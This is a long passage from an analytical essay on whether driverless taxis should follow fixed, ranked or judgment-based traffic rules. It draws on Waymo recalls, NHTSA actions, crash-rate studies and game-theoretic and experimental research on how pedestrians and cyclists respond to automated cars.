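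This arrangement resembles ranked rules but differs in two ways. First, the checking layer is itself based on AI. It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is less like a list of formulas than the word "hard" suggests. Second, the model that proposes the paths also produces signals for checking them. If the layer relies on those signals, one mistake about the scene could affect both the path and the check.

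Second, Waymo's account leaves out the ranking and the exceptions. Bindley reported that the company's cars cross double yellow lines to pass stopped trucks, so the system must either treat a stopped truck as a legal exception or let other priorities override some laws. A cyclist in San Francisco cannot tell which it does, or what else counts as a good enough reason.

### A contract people can read

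A published rulebook full of formulas would not help the cyclist much either. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA, Tsipursky (2026) calls for a plain-language "safety contract" that would tell people what a robotaxi does in foreseeable exceptional situations, such as meeting an ambulance crew, a school bus, a blocked lane or a cyclist.

Tsipursky accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but argues that crash statistics don't capture problems such as blocking an ambulance. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants those standards to cover exceptional situations by having manufacturers identify high-risk conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict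 with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or the safety of people outside the car. Manufacturers would then demonstrate what the car does in each condition and when its confidence drops.

The proposal also defines the powers of a person who helps a stuck taxi remotely. Regulators would know which actions that person can authorize, how the company records them, and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. Without such limits, a company could publish strict rules for its software and let a remote helper waive them.

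Tsipursky does not draft the contract, but an entry for the van might read: "Our taxis cross a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle only after waiting one minute, and never when a cyclist is alongside or an oncoming car is within 200 meters." A cyclist could remember at least the part about cyclists. The city could also enforce the rule, since one video of a taxi pulling out beside a cyclist would show a breach.

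### Where judgment comes back in

That entry still leaves the taxi to decide whether the van is a "stopped vehicle." This is easy if the van has its hazard lights on and nobody inside, but harder for a garbage truck that moves every thirty seconds or the last car in a line waiting for a light around the corner. To classify them, the taxi has to predict whether they will move, and if it is wrong, it may overtake a whole line of traffic on the wrong side of the road. The Ford principles also use the term "unreasonable risk," a legal standard of the kind that Montana's attorney general could not turn into a number.

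Predicting greater harm is just as difficult. Wongpiromsarn points out that the original rulebooks could be used to judge an outcome only after everyone's movements were known. A planner has to choose beforehand, so each rule also needs a way to measure risk and a limit on how much to accept.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car traveling at 15 meters per second approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 meters ahead. Avoiding a collision with them ranks first and staying in the lane ranks second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. The car can keep going, slow gently, brake to a stop, or move a meter sideways. If it keeps going, it has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 percent because some pedestrians think it is yielding and step out, though it would hit them at about 13 meters per second instead of 15. Stopping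 or moving over avoids any collision.

Any of the four choices can be best under this one ranking. If the rule allows a 0.1 percent chance of collision, the car keeps going. If it allows less, the car stops, or moves over if leaving the lane by a meter is acceptable. If the rule limits only the worst possible impact, and the limit falls between the two collision speeds, the car slows gently. Publishing the order of the rules therefore reveals much less about what the car will do than it seems to, unless the company also publishes the risk measures and limits.

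The right order may also depend on the situation. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, sorted 19 driving rules they wrote into ranked groups and compared the results with people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios. The rulebook matched those preferences about 81 percent of the time, a good result given that a typical individual agreed with the group only about 84 percent of the time.

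When Chang and colleagues adjusted the ranking for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86 percent. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard ranking favored swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The improvement supports the defenders of judgment, although part of it probably came from fitting each ranking to the same answers used to score it.

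Small changes in wording also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues tested whether the car's center, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed. In about 171 other cases, the deciding rule changed.

Exceptions also accumulate. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups, including one against scaring farm animals. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with their thresholds, but those for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no path can violate.

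Although nobody on the street could predict the result of 200 ranked rules, a cyclist mainly needs to know the few near the top that protect cyclists, and those hold regardless of the rules below them. The behavior that remains hard to predict mostly affects comfort and delay. Even when a taxi suddenly crosses the line to avoid a child whom the oncoming driver cannot see, the Ford principles require it to keep its distance from that driver. The driver may be surprised but should not be in danger, as long as the taxi has judged the distance correctly.

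### Testing judgment within bounds

Supporters of ranked rules can accept that judgment comes back in, and reply that stated limits make it possible to test. Chang and colleagues describe two real incidents. In one, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo, which swerved into the next lane and nearly into oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, apparently for comfort. Both cars left their lanes, but under the Ford principles only the first had a permissible reason, and then only if it kept its distance from everyone else. (If the puddle was deep enough to make the Tesla lose control, that would need another look.)

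Software can make some of these distinctions. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes Manas and Paschke's framework for writing traffic rules as base rules with layers of exceptions. A monitor can then report whether a violation occurred and whether an exception justified it.

Chang and colleagues also built a program that searches for failures. It varies the details of a simulated scene, such as another car's speed, runs the driving system, scores the result against the rulebook, and uses the score to choose the next variation. In a strict ranking, each rule is worth twice as much as the one below it, so breaking the top rule of 19 loses 262,144 points and breaking all the others together loses 262,143. The scenes included 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California.

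The two driving systems in the test, a simple path follower and one trained by reinforcement learning, broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 percent of runs. Those rates are less alarming than they sound because the rules cover comfort and staying centered in the lane, and the test program searched for situations likely to cause violations. The scores, which range from 0 to 1, where 1 means breaking every rule, are more informative. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the path follower averaged 0.47 and the trained system averaged 0.25. The test could therefore compare a learned driver with a programmed one without examining how either made its decisions.

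An examiner could test the taxi the same way by replacing the van with a garbage truck, a bus at its stop or a line of cars at a light. Some of the taxi's decisions would be debatable, but it would fail if it crossed the line when no published exception applied, and the company could not defend the crossing by citing the weights in its planner.

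## Can rules be written for the situations that matter?

Before an examiner can fail a driverless taxi for crossing the line without a published exception, somebody has to write the exceptions in terms the taxi's software can apply. Lawyers and computer scientists have tried for decades to put traffic law into that form. Since 2025, recalls and investigations of driverless taxis have also shown where written rules help and where they don't.

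### Traffic law as code

Much of traffic law suits a computer fairly well. The Dutch traffic regulations are short and mostly concrete, and they specify which rule takes priority in many conflicts. For example, drivers must not block a junction, but they must also obey a police officer who signals them to stop in one. A separate article puts officers' instructions above signs and rules. Other articles put traffic lights above priority signs, and temporary signs above permanent ones.

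Other provisions leave more to the driver. A Dutch driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is too close to stop reasonably, and may use a motorway shoulder only in an emergency. A general ban on causing danger or obstructing traffic can override any specific rule. A programmer can rank that ban first but cannot list everything it forbids. In the case of the double-parked van, the ban could count against both crossing the line, which could cause danger, and waiting, which could obstruct traffic.

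McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, argue that how easily a law can be formalized depends on whom it addresses. Rules for manufacturers, such as those on brake design, are fairly easy to formalize because they give precise instructions that engineers can follow without thinking about traffic. Rules for drivers use flexible terms such as "reasonable care" because they have to cover situations that nobody foresaw. A car that meets every rule for manufacturers can therefore still break the law when it drives.

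Some driving rules also assume a human driver. Rule 161 of the UK's Highway Code, the official guide to using the road, tells drivers to use their mirrors, which makes little sense for a car with rear-facing sensors. Drivers must also make sure that children wear seat belts. Once there is no driver, a legislature has to decide whether that duty passes to the software, to an adult passenger or to nobody.

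Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in 2025, translate some of the Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into logic. Rule 171, on stop signs, comes out cleanly:

$$\text{at a junction} \wedge \text{stop sign} \wedge \text{solid white line} \wedge \neg\,\text{exception} \Rightarrow \text{must stop behind the line}$$

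The symbol $\wedge$ means "and," and $\neg$ means "not." The first three conditions are either true or false, and a camera can check them. But Rule 171 also requires the driver to wait for a safe gap before moving off, which the translation omits. Defining a safe gap requires a formula like the ones in RSS, along with assumptions about how other people will drive.

The translation of Rule 170 is less accurate. The rule advises turning drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, the road that the driver is turning into or out of. In the translation, a vehicle at a junction should give way to any pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross, whether or not the vehicle is turning and whichever road the pedestrian is crossing. A taxi that applied this literally while driving straight ahead would stop for somebody waiting to cross a side street.

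A programmer could easily restore both conditions. "Waiting to cross" is harder to write as a rule, because a person at the curb may be about to step out, waiting for a bus or reading a phone. Drivers judge this from posture and gaze, which a car's list of nearby objects may omit.

Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every exception. They write the known exceptions into the rule, such as the one for emergency vehicles, and add an open exception for any vehicle with its own justification. A separate program, acting as a police officer or judge, later reviews the violation and may impose a penalty. This keeps the rule readable, but a cyclist who has read it still cannot tell when a car will use the open exception. In the prototype, a car in a hurry may skip a stop if it detects nobody it could hit. Ford's engineers would not allow that, because saving time is not one of their grounds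 for breaking an explicit rule.

The framework also assumes that the sensors are right, so its reasoning starts from facts such as "the traffic light is red." That simplification is fair in a study of legal logic, but some of the worst robotaxi failures of 2026 probably happened before any legal reasoning could start.

### A digital highway code

In 2019, researchers writing with a driverless-car company called for a complete, public, machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions, which they named a Digital Highway Code. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels et al., 2021) says this code would specify when a car may cross the center line to get around an obstruction, mount the sidewalk or drive through a broken traffic light. Every company's taxis would then respond to a double-parked van in the same way, and a cyclist could look up what they would do.

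Some developers want this too. "Tell me in advance!" one engineer told Tennant and colleagues, complaining that the law often determines who is liable only after a crash, which doesn't help someone programming a car.

Tennant and colleagues are wary of a digital highway code. They describe four layers of order on the road: the laws of physics, legal duties, official advice, and what people actually do. These layers often conflict. The Highway Code advises drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but British drivers often do it to let somebody else go first. If a digital code contained only the official advice, a driverless taxi might misinterpret the flash. If it included the habit, the government would be endorsing something it advises against. Police, courts and common sense keep such conflicts manageable among people, but software needs a definite instruction.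 Tennant and colleagues fear that a digital code would merge the layers into one, turn soft advice into hard rules and impose the same rules on very different places.

They also worry about who would write the rules. Motoring groups helped shape twentieth-century road rules, and American pedestrians who had once shared the street became "jaywalkers." Promoters of driverless cars have already suggested that pedestrians should behave more predictably, or even carry radio tags that sensors can detect.

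These are good reasons for a public debate, but they are less clearly reasons against a public code. A company has to turn soft advice into numbers anyway, and without a public code it does so privately. The weakest part of the 2019 proposal is the word "complete." The scholar Stanley Fish, whom Tennant and colleagues quote, seems right that no set of rules can be explicit enough to cover every situation. An incomplete code could still settle common situations, including the van.

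### A known rule in the wrong order

Only some robotaxi failures occur in unexpected situations that the cars "have no script to handle," as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts it. The best-documented case involved a rule that every licensed driver knows.

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles," such as public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, it moved the car forward.

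Those features were not new, but the behavior appeared only after a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction. The wrong order of priorities had apparently done no harm until this update changed a different component. Road tests before August might well have missed the error, but a school official reading a published ranking of priorities could have spotted it.

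Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The case favors rules, whether fixed or ranked, because the right response was known in advance and hardly varies from street to street. A hard constraint against passing a school bus with its stop arm out would have kept the car from passing, whatever it predicted, as long as it detected the arm.

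But it is not clear that correcting the order was enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began looking into whether the update had failed to stop the violations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The rule also requires a car to judge when a bus is about to load or unload. NHTSA asked Waymo for records of every case of passing a bus with its arm out, and also of cases where the bus showed signs of preparing to load or unload.

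### Closed lanes and flooded roads

When a row of cones closes a lane to ordinary traffic, drivers have to obey it much as they would a sign. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May entries to the cars wrongly prioritizing avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone.

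The "and/or" matters because the two causes need different repairs. If a car enters a closed lane to avoid a truck, a better ranking can prevent it, but if the software never classifies the lane as closed, a rule about closed lanes has no effect, however high it ranks. Waymo's June update addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone.

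A rule can thus allow for poor recognition by applying before the car is sure. Let $p$ be the probability that a lane is closed, $C_e$ the cost of entering a closed lane, and $C_n$ the cost of needlessly avoiding an open one. Avoiding the lane is better when $pC_e > (1-p)C_n$, or

$$p > \frac{C_n}{C_n + C_e}$$

If entering a closed lane is 99 times as bad as avoiding an open one, the car should stay out whenever the probability that the lane is closed is above 1 percent. A regulator could fix and publish that threshold, but the car would still have to estimate the probability. If it estimated 0.1 percent for a lane full of road workers, it would follow the rule and drive in.

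Waymo began resuming freeway trips on June 25. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

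California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the company's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then also stopped using freeways in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 19 it filed a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had no permanent fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

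Supporters of judgment and supporters of fixed rules can both cite this record. A person who misses one sign usually works out from the cones, trucks and people in bright vests that the lane is closed, and a system with a better general understanding of scenes might do the same. More rules about closed lanes would not give it that understanding. But when recognition failed repeatedly, the DMV fell back on about the simplest fixed rule available, which was to keep Waymos off freeways. Anyone can check whether a Waymo is on a freeway. The rule is far too broad, since it also keeps the cars out of thousands of miles of open lanes, but its benefit does not depend on how well they recognize cones.

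Waymo used a similar remedy for flooding. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect: on faster roads, its cars might slow for such water but not stop. As an interim measure, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places where they were likely to encounter flooding.

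Here the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. Traffic codes seldom specify how deep the water must be before a driver has to stop, so this is the closest case in the record to a missing rule. Such a rule is easy to write, though supporters of judgment can say that a sensible driver doesn't need one. The US National Weather Service already gives one to human drivers: "Turn around, don't drown."

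### Instructions from the police

The Dutch rule that drivers must obey an officer's instructions looks simple to formalize as "if an authorized official signals a driver to do something, the driver must do it." Two incidents behind Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban show how much the word "signals" can cover.

In a rolling roadblock, one or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get past one. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers.

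Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no direct rule covers a situation like a rolling roadblock, because driving is a social activity as well as a legal one. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before meeting one, but still slowed down and stayed behind the weaving patrol car. The general rule that drivers must obey the police did apply, but the robotaxi seems not to have recognized the weaving patrol car as a police order.

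This is some of the best evidence for judgment. A programmer can now add rolling roadblocks to a list, but the police will improvise something else next year. Still, a cruder rule, never to overtake a moving police car with its lights on, might have worked here. The taxi would occasionally lose a few minutes behind an officer who had simply left the lights on, but that does little harm by the test that Justice Cardozo's opinion suggested.

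The second recall of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already completed an update by November 6.

The rule about obeying officers does not specify how long an instruction lasts once the driver can no longer see the officer who gave it. A human driver remembers being told to wait and assumes that the officer is still behind the truck. A designer could add a rule that the taxi must wait until an officer waves it on, but if the officer has left, the taxi will block the intersection until somebody intervenes.

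### When stopping causes the harm

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at the affected intersections and held up traffic. California law requires drivers to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop. Waymo's cars had that rule and mostly followed it. The company said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

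Advocates of a digital highway code gave broken traffic lights as one of the situations it would clarify. A clearer rule would not have helped much during the blackout, because the delay came from the fallback, which was to ask remote workers for help. That works when cars need help one at a time, but in a blackout they all need it at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer three requests a minute, for a total of 30. If cars send 25 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 40, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes.

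Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This change would rely more on the car and less on remote assistance.

*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that NHTSA's July 2026 warning followed complaints from cities including San Francisco and Austin. First responders described driverless cars, particularly Waymo's, as "backsliding," with cars freezing on active roads, committing traffic violations and failing to interpret basic safety markers. NHTSA required the companies to attend meetings by the end of July and bring solutions they could put in place immediately, but it did not order a particular change to the software.

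A car that freezes is usually following a fixed safety rule, "when unsure, stop and ask," as its designers intended. The rule is a good one for a single car on a quiet street, but the blackout and the blocked fire trucks are evidence against applying it everywhere. A car that is unsure how to proceed can still get out of an ambulance's path, and a ranking of priorities could put that above waiting for advice.

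However, Waymo already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, and those features caused its cars to pass the school buses. A driverless car has to move for a fire truck but stay stopped for a school bus, even if it is blocking the bus. No general principle about priority vehicles requires both actions. A ranking with stated exceptions can, and it handles these two failures better than the other two positions do. But whoever writes the ranking has to think of the school bus beforehand, and Waymo put that exception first only after the violations had begun.

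### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's cars nonetheless crash much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a July 2026 study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The institute left out minor crashes, which robotaxi companies must report but human drivers often don't.

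The human average in this comparison includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly above the human one, though it had driven few miles there. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, despite having sensors that don't need light. These limits seem unlikely to account for the overall gap of 68 percent.

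The data end in 2024, before any of the incidents above, and come mostly from city streets, so they provide almost no evidence about freeway construction zones. More recent crash data might not reveal these problems either, because most of the incidents involved no crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026. But even if each incident had carried a one-in-ten chance of a collision, there would have been about a 31 percent chance of no collisions in all 11.

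A rare disaster would hardly change the crash rate. If a Waymo had killed a road worker during those 50 million miles, Waymo's rate would have risen from 1.28 crashes per million miles to 1.30, and the reduction would still have rounded to 68 percent. The rate is a sound basis for deciding whether to ride in a Waymo or drive, but it gives road crews little reassurance. Crash rates also omit harm that happens without a crash, such as a patient's death after a stalled taxi delays an ambulance. An average also hides failures that cluster across a fleet, such as the seven entries into closed lanes on May 18.

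Waymo's low crash rate doesn't favor either side, though both cite it, because the system combines learned judgment with fixed limits and the rate applies to the combination. To find out which part works, a regulator would need failure rates for particular situations, such as the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations but not how many stopped buses the cars encountered, so the share could be one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

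## Do people cope better with machines they can predict?

A driverless taxi's safety and speed in a city also depend on how other people respond to it. Supporters of fixed public rules expect people to respond better to a car they can predict. Surden and Williams worried that pedestrians would find driverless cars too hard to read. Other researchers worry instead that pedestrians will learn that the cars always stop, and will walk out in front of them.

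### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats crossing a street as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but a collision is bad for both. Pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or not looking.

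Suppose that going first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit costs 100. If $q$ is the chance that the car will not yield, stepping out pays when

$$(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 100 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{1}{101}$$

Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing in front of a car that stops, loses 100 if the car hits them, and gets 0 by waiting. If they think 2 percent of human drivers won't stop, stepping out is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so they wait. If they think only one automated car in 10,000 won't stop, stepping out is worth about 0.99, so they cross. The greater the loss from a collision, the lower the failure rate they will accept. If they count a collision as a loss of a million, they will cross only if they believe the car fails to yield less than once in a million encounters.

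Millard-Ball assumes that the car has room to brake. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, his argument also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are automated. If half the cars in the example were automated but looked like the rest, the chance of meeting one that wouldn't stop would be about 1 percent, still just high enough to make the pedestrian wait. A Waymo, however, is easy to recognize by the sensors on its roof.

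*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) applies similar reasoning to a cyclist. Stopping is always the automated car's best move, so the cyclist always goes first. Against a human driver, the game has a solution in which the driver goes ahead about 3 percent of the time and the cyclist yields about 94 percent of the time. A small chance that the driver won't stop can therefore make the cyclist yield almost every time, and a car that always stops removes that chance.

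### When commitment helps

The table below adds the car's results to the crossing game. Each cell lists the pedestrian's result first, and we assume that the car's owner also loses 100 in a collision.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

A pedestrian who knows that a car cannot stop will wait, but one who knows that it will always stop will go first. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up one's own options can be an advantage if the other side finds out in time to respond. The advantage depends on which options one gives up, and a car that can only yield will lose to any pedestrian who knows this. Millard-Ball observes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who prefers death to losing, and an automated car cannot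 do that.

Committing to a move is less competitive when people mainly want to avoid making the same one. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass as soon as one clearly picks a side, and aircraft collision-avoidance equipment can have one aircraft climb while the other descends.

A predictable traffic rule is easier to exploit when other people can trigger it. A rule to stop for anyone who steps out lets any pedestrian stop the taxi at will. Mobileye's RSS has a similar weakness. It requires a car to give up its right of way when another driver doesn't respect it, so a driver who pushes in will usually get through. The ban on crossing a solid line doesn't give other people this control. The taxi stays behind the double-parked van whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist can plan around the rule but can't use it to push the taxi back.

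### Do pedestrians take advantage?

Some of the evidence concerns only what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarizes an Australian survey of 493 people. In risky situations, they reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and thought crossing was less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them.

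Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, had 36 people deliver pizzas on foot in virtual reality. Participants could jaywalk through a gap in the traffic or wait for a safe and legal chance to cross, and they earned a little money for crossing. They jaywalked more often when the vehicle at the end of the gap was automated than when a person was driving it. In another part of the experiment, they could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. Şahin and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the lower risk of a crash, not to automation itself, as the crossing game would predict.

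Other simulator studies, however, suggest that pedestrians can be more cautious around automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues describe one with 180 people in which automated vehicles were among the factors linked to longer waits before crossing. In another, people were more hesitant in front of automated vehicles under some conditions, and relied mainly on how the vehicle moved. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, since pedestrians can't take advantage of a car that always stops until they have learned that it does.

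*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a test of a real vehicle that does not always yield. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. During a conflict, the vehicle chose between full speed and half speed every half second, using the Sequential Chicken model. In this model, a pedestrian and a car approach the same point and repeatedly choose whether to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to.

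The participants behaved much as the model predicted, and when the vehicle did not yield, nearly all of them had done so by the time they got close. Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of conflicts, but the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to keep the contests evenly matched, so this figure is a poor guide to who would go first on a street. The vehicle also traveled at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. The model fitted their choices best when a collision was assumed to be only as bad as losing three seconds, which is far too small a penalty for a real car.

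A person riding in the vehicle held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go, and did so in three of the 540 crossings. The pedestrians in those crossings said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing this person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. Three crossings are far too few to estimate how common such behavior would be, but they show people acting more aggressively because they knew someone could stop the vehicle.

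These studies make exploitation plausible, but they don't show how common it would be in a city. Most participants faced no real danger, and few had the months of experience with one company's cars that a San Francisco pedestrian may have.

### When the prediction is wrong

A pedestrian depends most on predicting a car correctly when it is too close to escape but can still stop. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, calculate where this "trust zone" begins and ends. A car moving at speed $v$ needs a distance of

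$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt_c + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $t_c$ is its reaction time, $\mu$ measures the grip of its tires and $g$ is gravity. For the pedestrian to get clear without the car's help, the car must be at least

$$d_{\text{escape}} = vt_p + \frac{wv}{u}$$

away, where $t_p$ is the pedestrian's reaction time, $w$ is the width of the car and $u$ is the pedestrian's speed.

For example, a car 1.9 meters wide might be traveling at 30 km/h on a dry road ($\mu = 0.7$), with a reaction time of half a second. If the pedestrian reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 meters per second, the trust zone runs from about 9 to 20 meters in front of the car. A pedestrian more than 20 meters away can correct a wrong guess about the car, but inside the zone only the car can correct it.

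People may trust a signal too much if it has always been right before. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 60 people in a walk-in simulator. A virtual car had a bright band of light that pulsed to signal that it was yielding, and the researchers told participants what the light meant. Without the light, the car sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on. In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, and the car yielded each of those times.

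On the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h, fast enough to cover that distance in less than three seconds. Twenty-one participants (35%) walked onto the road. Their trust in the car then dropped sharply. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that something similar could happen without a fault if a car signaled that it was yielding to somebody farther down the road.

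The experiment tested a light, but a driving rule that cars nearly always follow could have the same effect. If taxis never crossed a solid line except to avoid a collision, cyclists might stop checking for the exception. This is a reason to require, as the Ford principles do, that the taxi keep a safe distance from everyone else even when it has a good reason to cross. Such reliance also makes software updates riskier, because people may keep expecting behavior that the company has changed.

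### Lawful or human-like

A car can be predictable because it follows written rules or because it drives as people usually do. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on focus groups with 65 people around Bristol, England, where both kinds of predictability came up. One cyclist had survived since 1975 by assuming every driver would do something unpredictable or dangerous. Several cyclists thought they would feel safer around cars that followed the Highway Code, especially its advice to leave plenty of room when overtaking.

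Other participants described how people get through traffic by departing from the code. A driver may catch the eye of a student looking at a phone at a crossing, and the two may silently agree that the car will go first. One participant wondered how such "consensual breaking of the rules" would work with an automated car. Another expected that a car that took no chances would wait two days to join a busy road. These were only expectations, but they show that people already rely on habits that aren't in the code.

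Gibea and Uszkai describe three proposals by the philosophers Nyholm and Smids for making mixed traffic work. Automated cars could learn to interpret and sometimes "bend" rules as people do, humans could stay involved in driving them, or technology could make human drivers behave more like machines. The choice matters because a car that strictly obeys a rule can surprise people where most drivers break it.

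Suppose a taxi brakes for a yellow light that most drivers on that street would run. The taxi and the car behind it are both going 50 km/h and can brake equally hard. If the driver behind expects the stop, they might react in 0.7 seconds and need a gap of about 10 meters. If they expect the taxi to go through, they might take 1.5 seconds and need about 21 meters. At a gap of 15 meters, only the driver who expected the stop would avoid hitting the taxi. A driver who hits it may be legally at fault, but the taxi was still hard for them to predict.

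In the early years of testing in California, companies' crash reports often described a human driver hitting an automated car from behind. That fits the idea that cars surprise people by obeying the rules, but rear-end crashes can also make up a large share of a car's crashes because it has fewer of other kinds. Human drivers in the insurance institute's study had 4.06 crashes per million miles, and Waymo had 1.28. If, for illustration, 25 percent of the human drivers' crashes and 60 percent of Waymo's were hits from behind, Waymo's share would be more than twice as large, yet other drivers would hit its cars from behind less often (0.77 times per million miles, against 1.02). To learn whether obedience surprises people, researchers would need to compare how often other drivers hit each kind of car when it stops where most drivers would keep going.

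Driving like a human doesn't always make an autonomous car easier to predict. Many people change lanes without signaling, and a self-driving taxi that copied them would give the driver behind less warning. The useful habits to copy are those that other people expect and use to coordinate.

### Explaining the machine to its driver

Some learned planners follow neither a written rule nor a familiar habit, so people may need an explanation to predict them. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) changed the last stage of such a planner so that its choices depended on named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist." A dashboard screen showed how strongly the system detected each concept. The researchers then observed how safety drivers, who ride along to take over if needed, reacted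 to the car on a private track.

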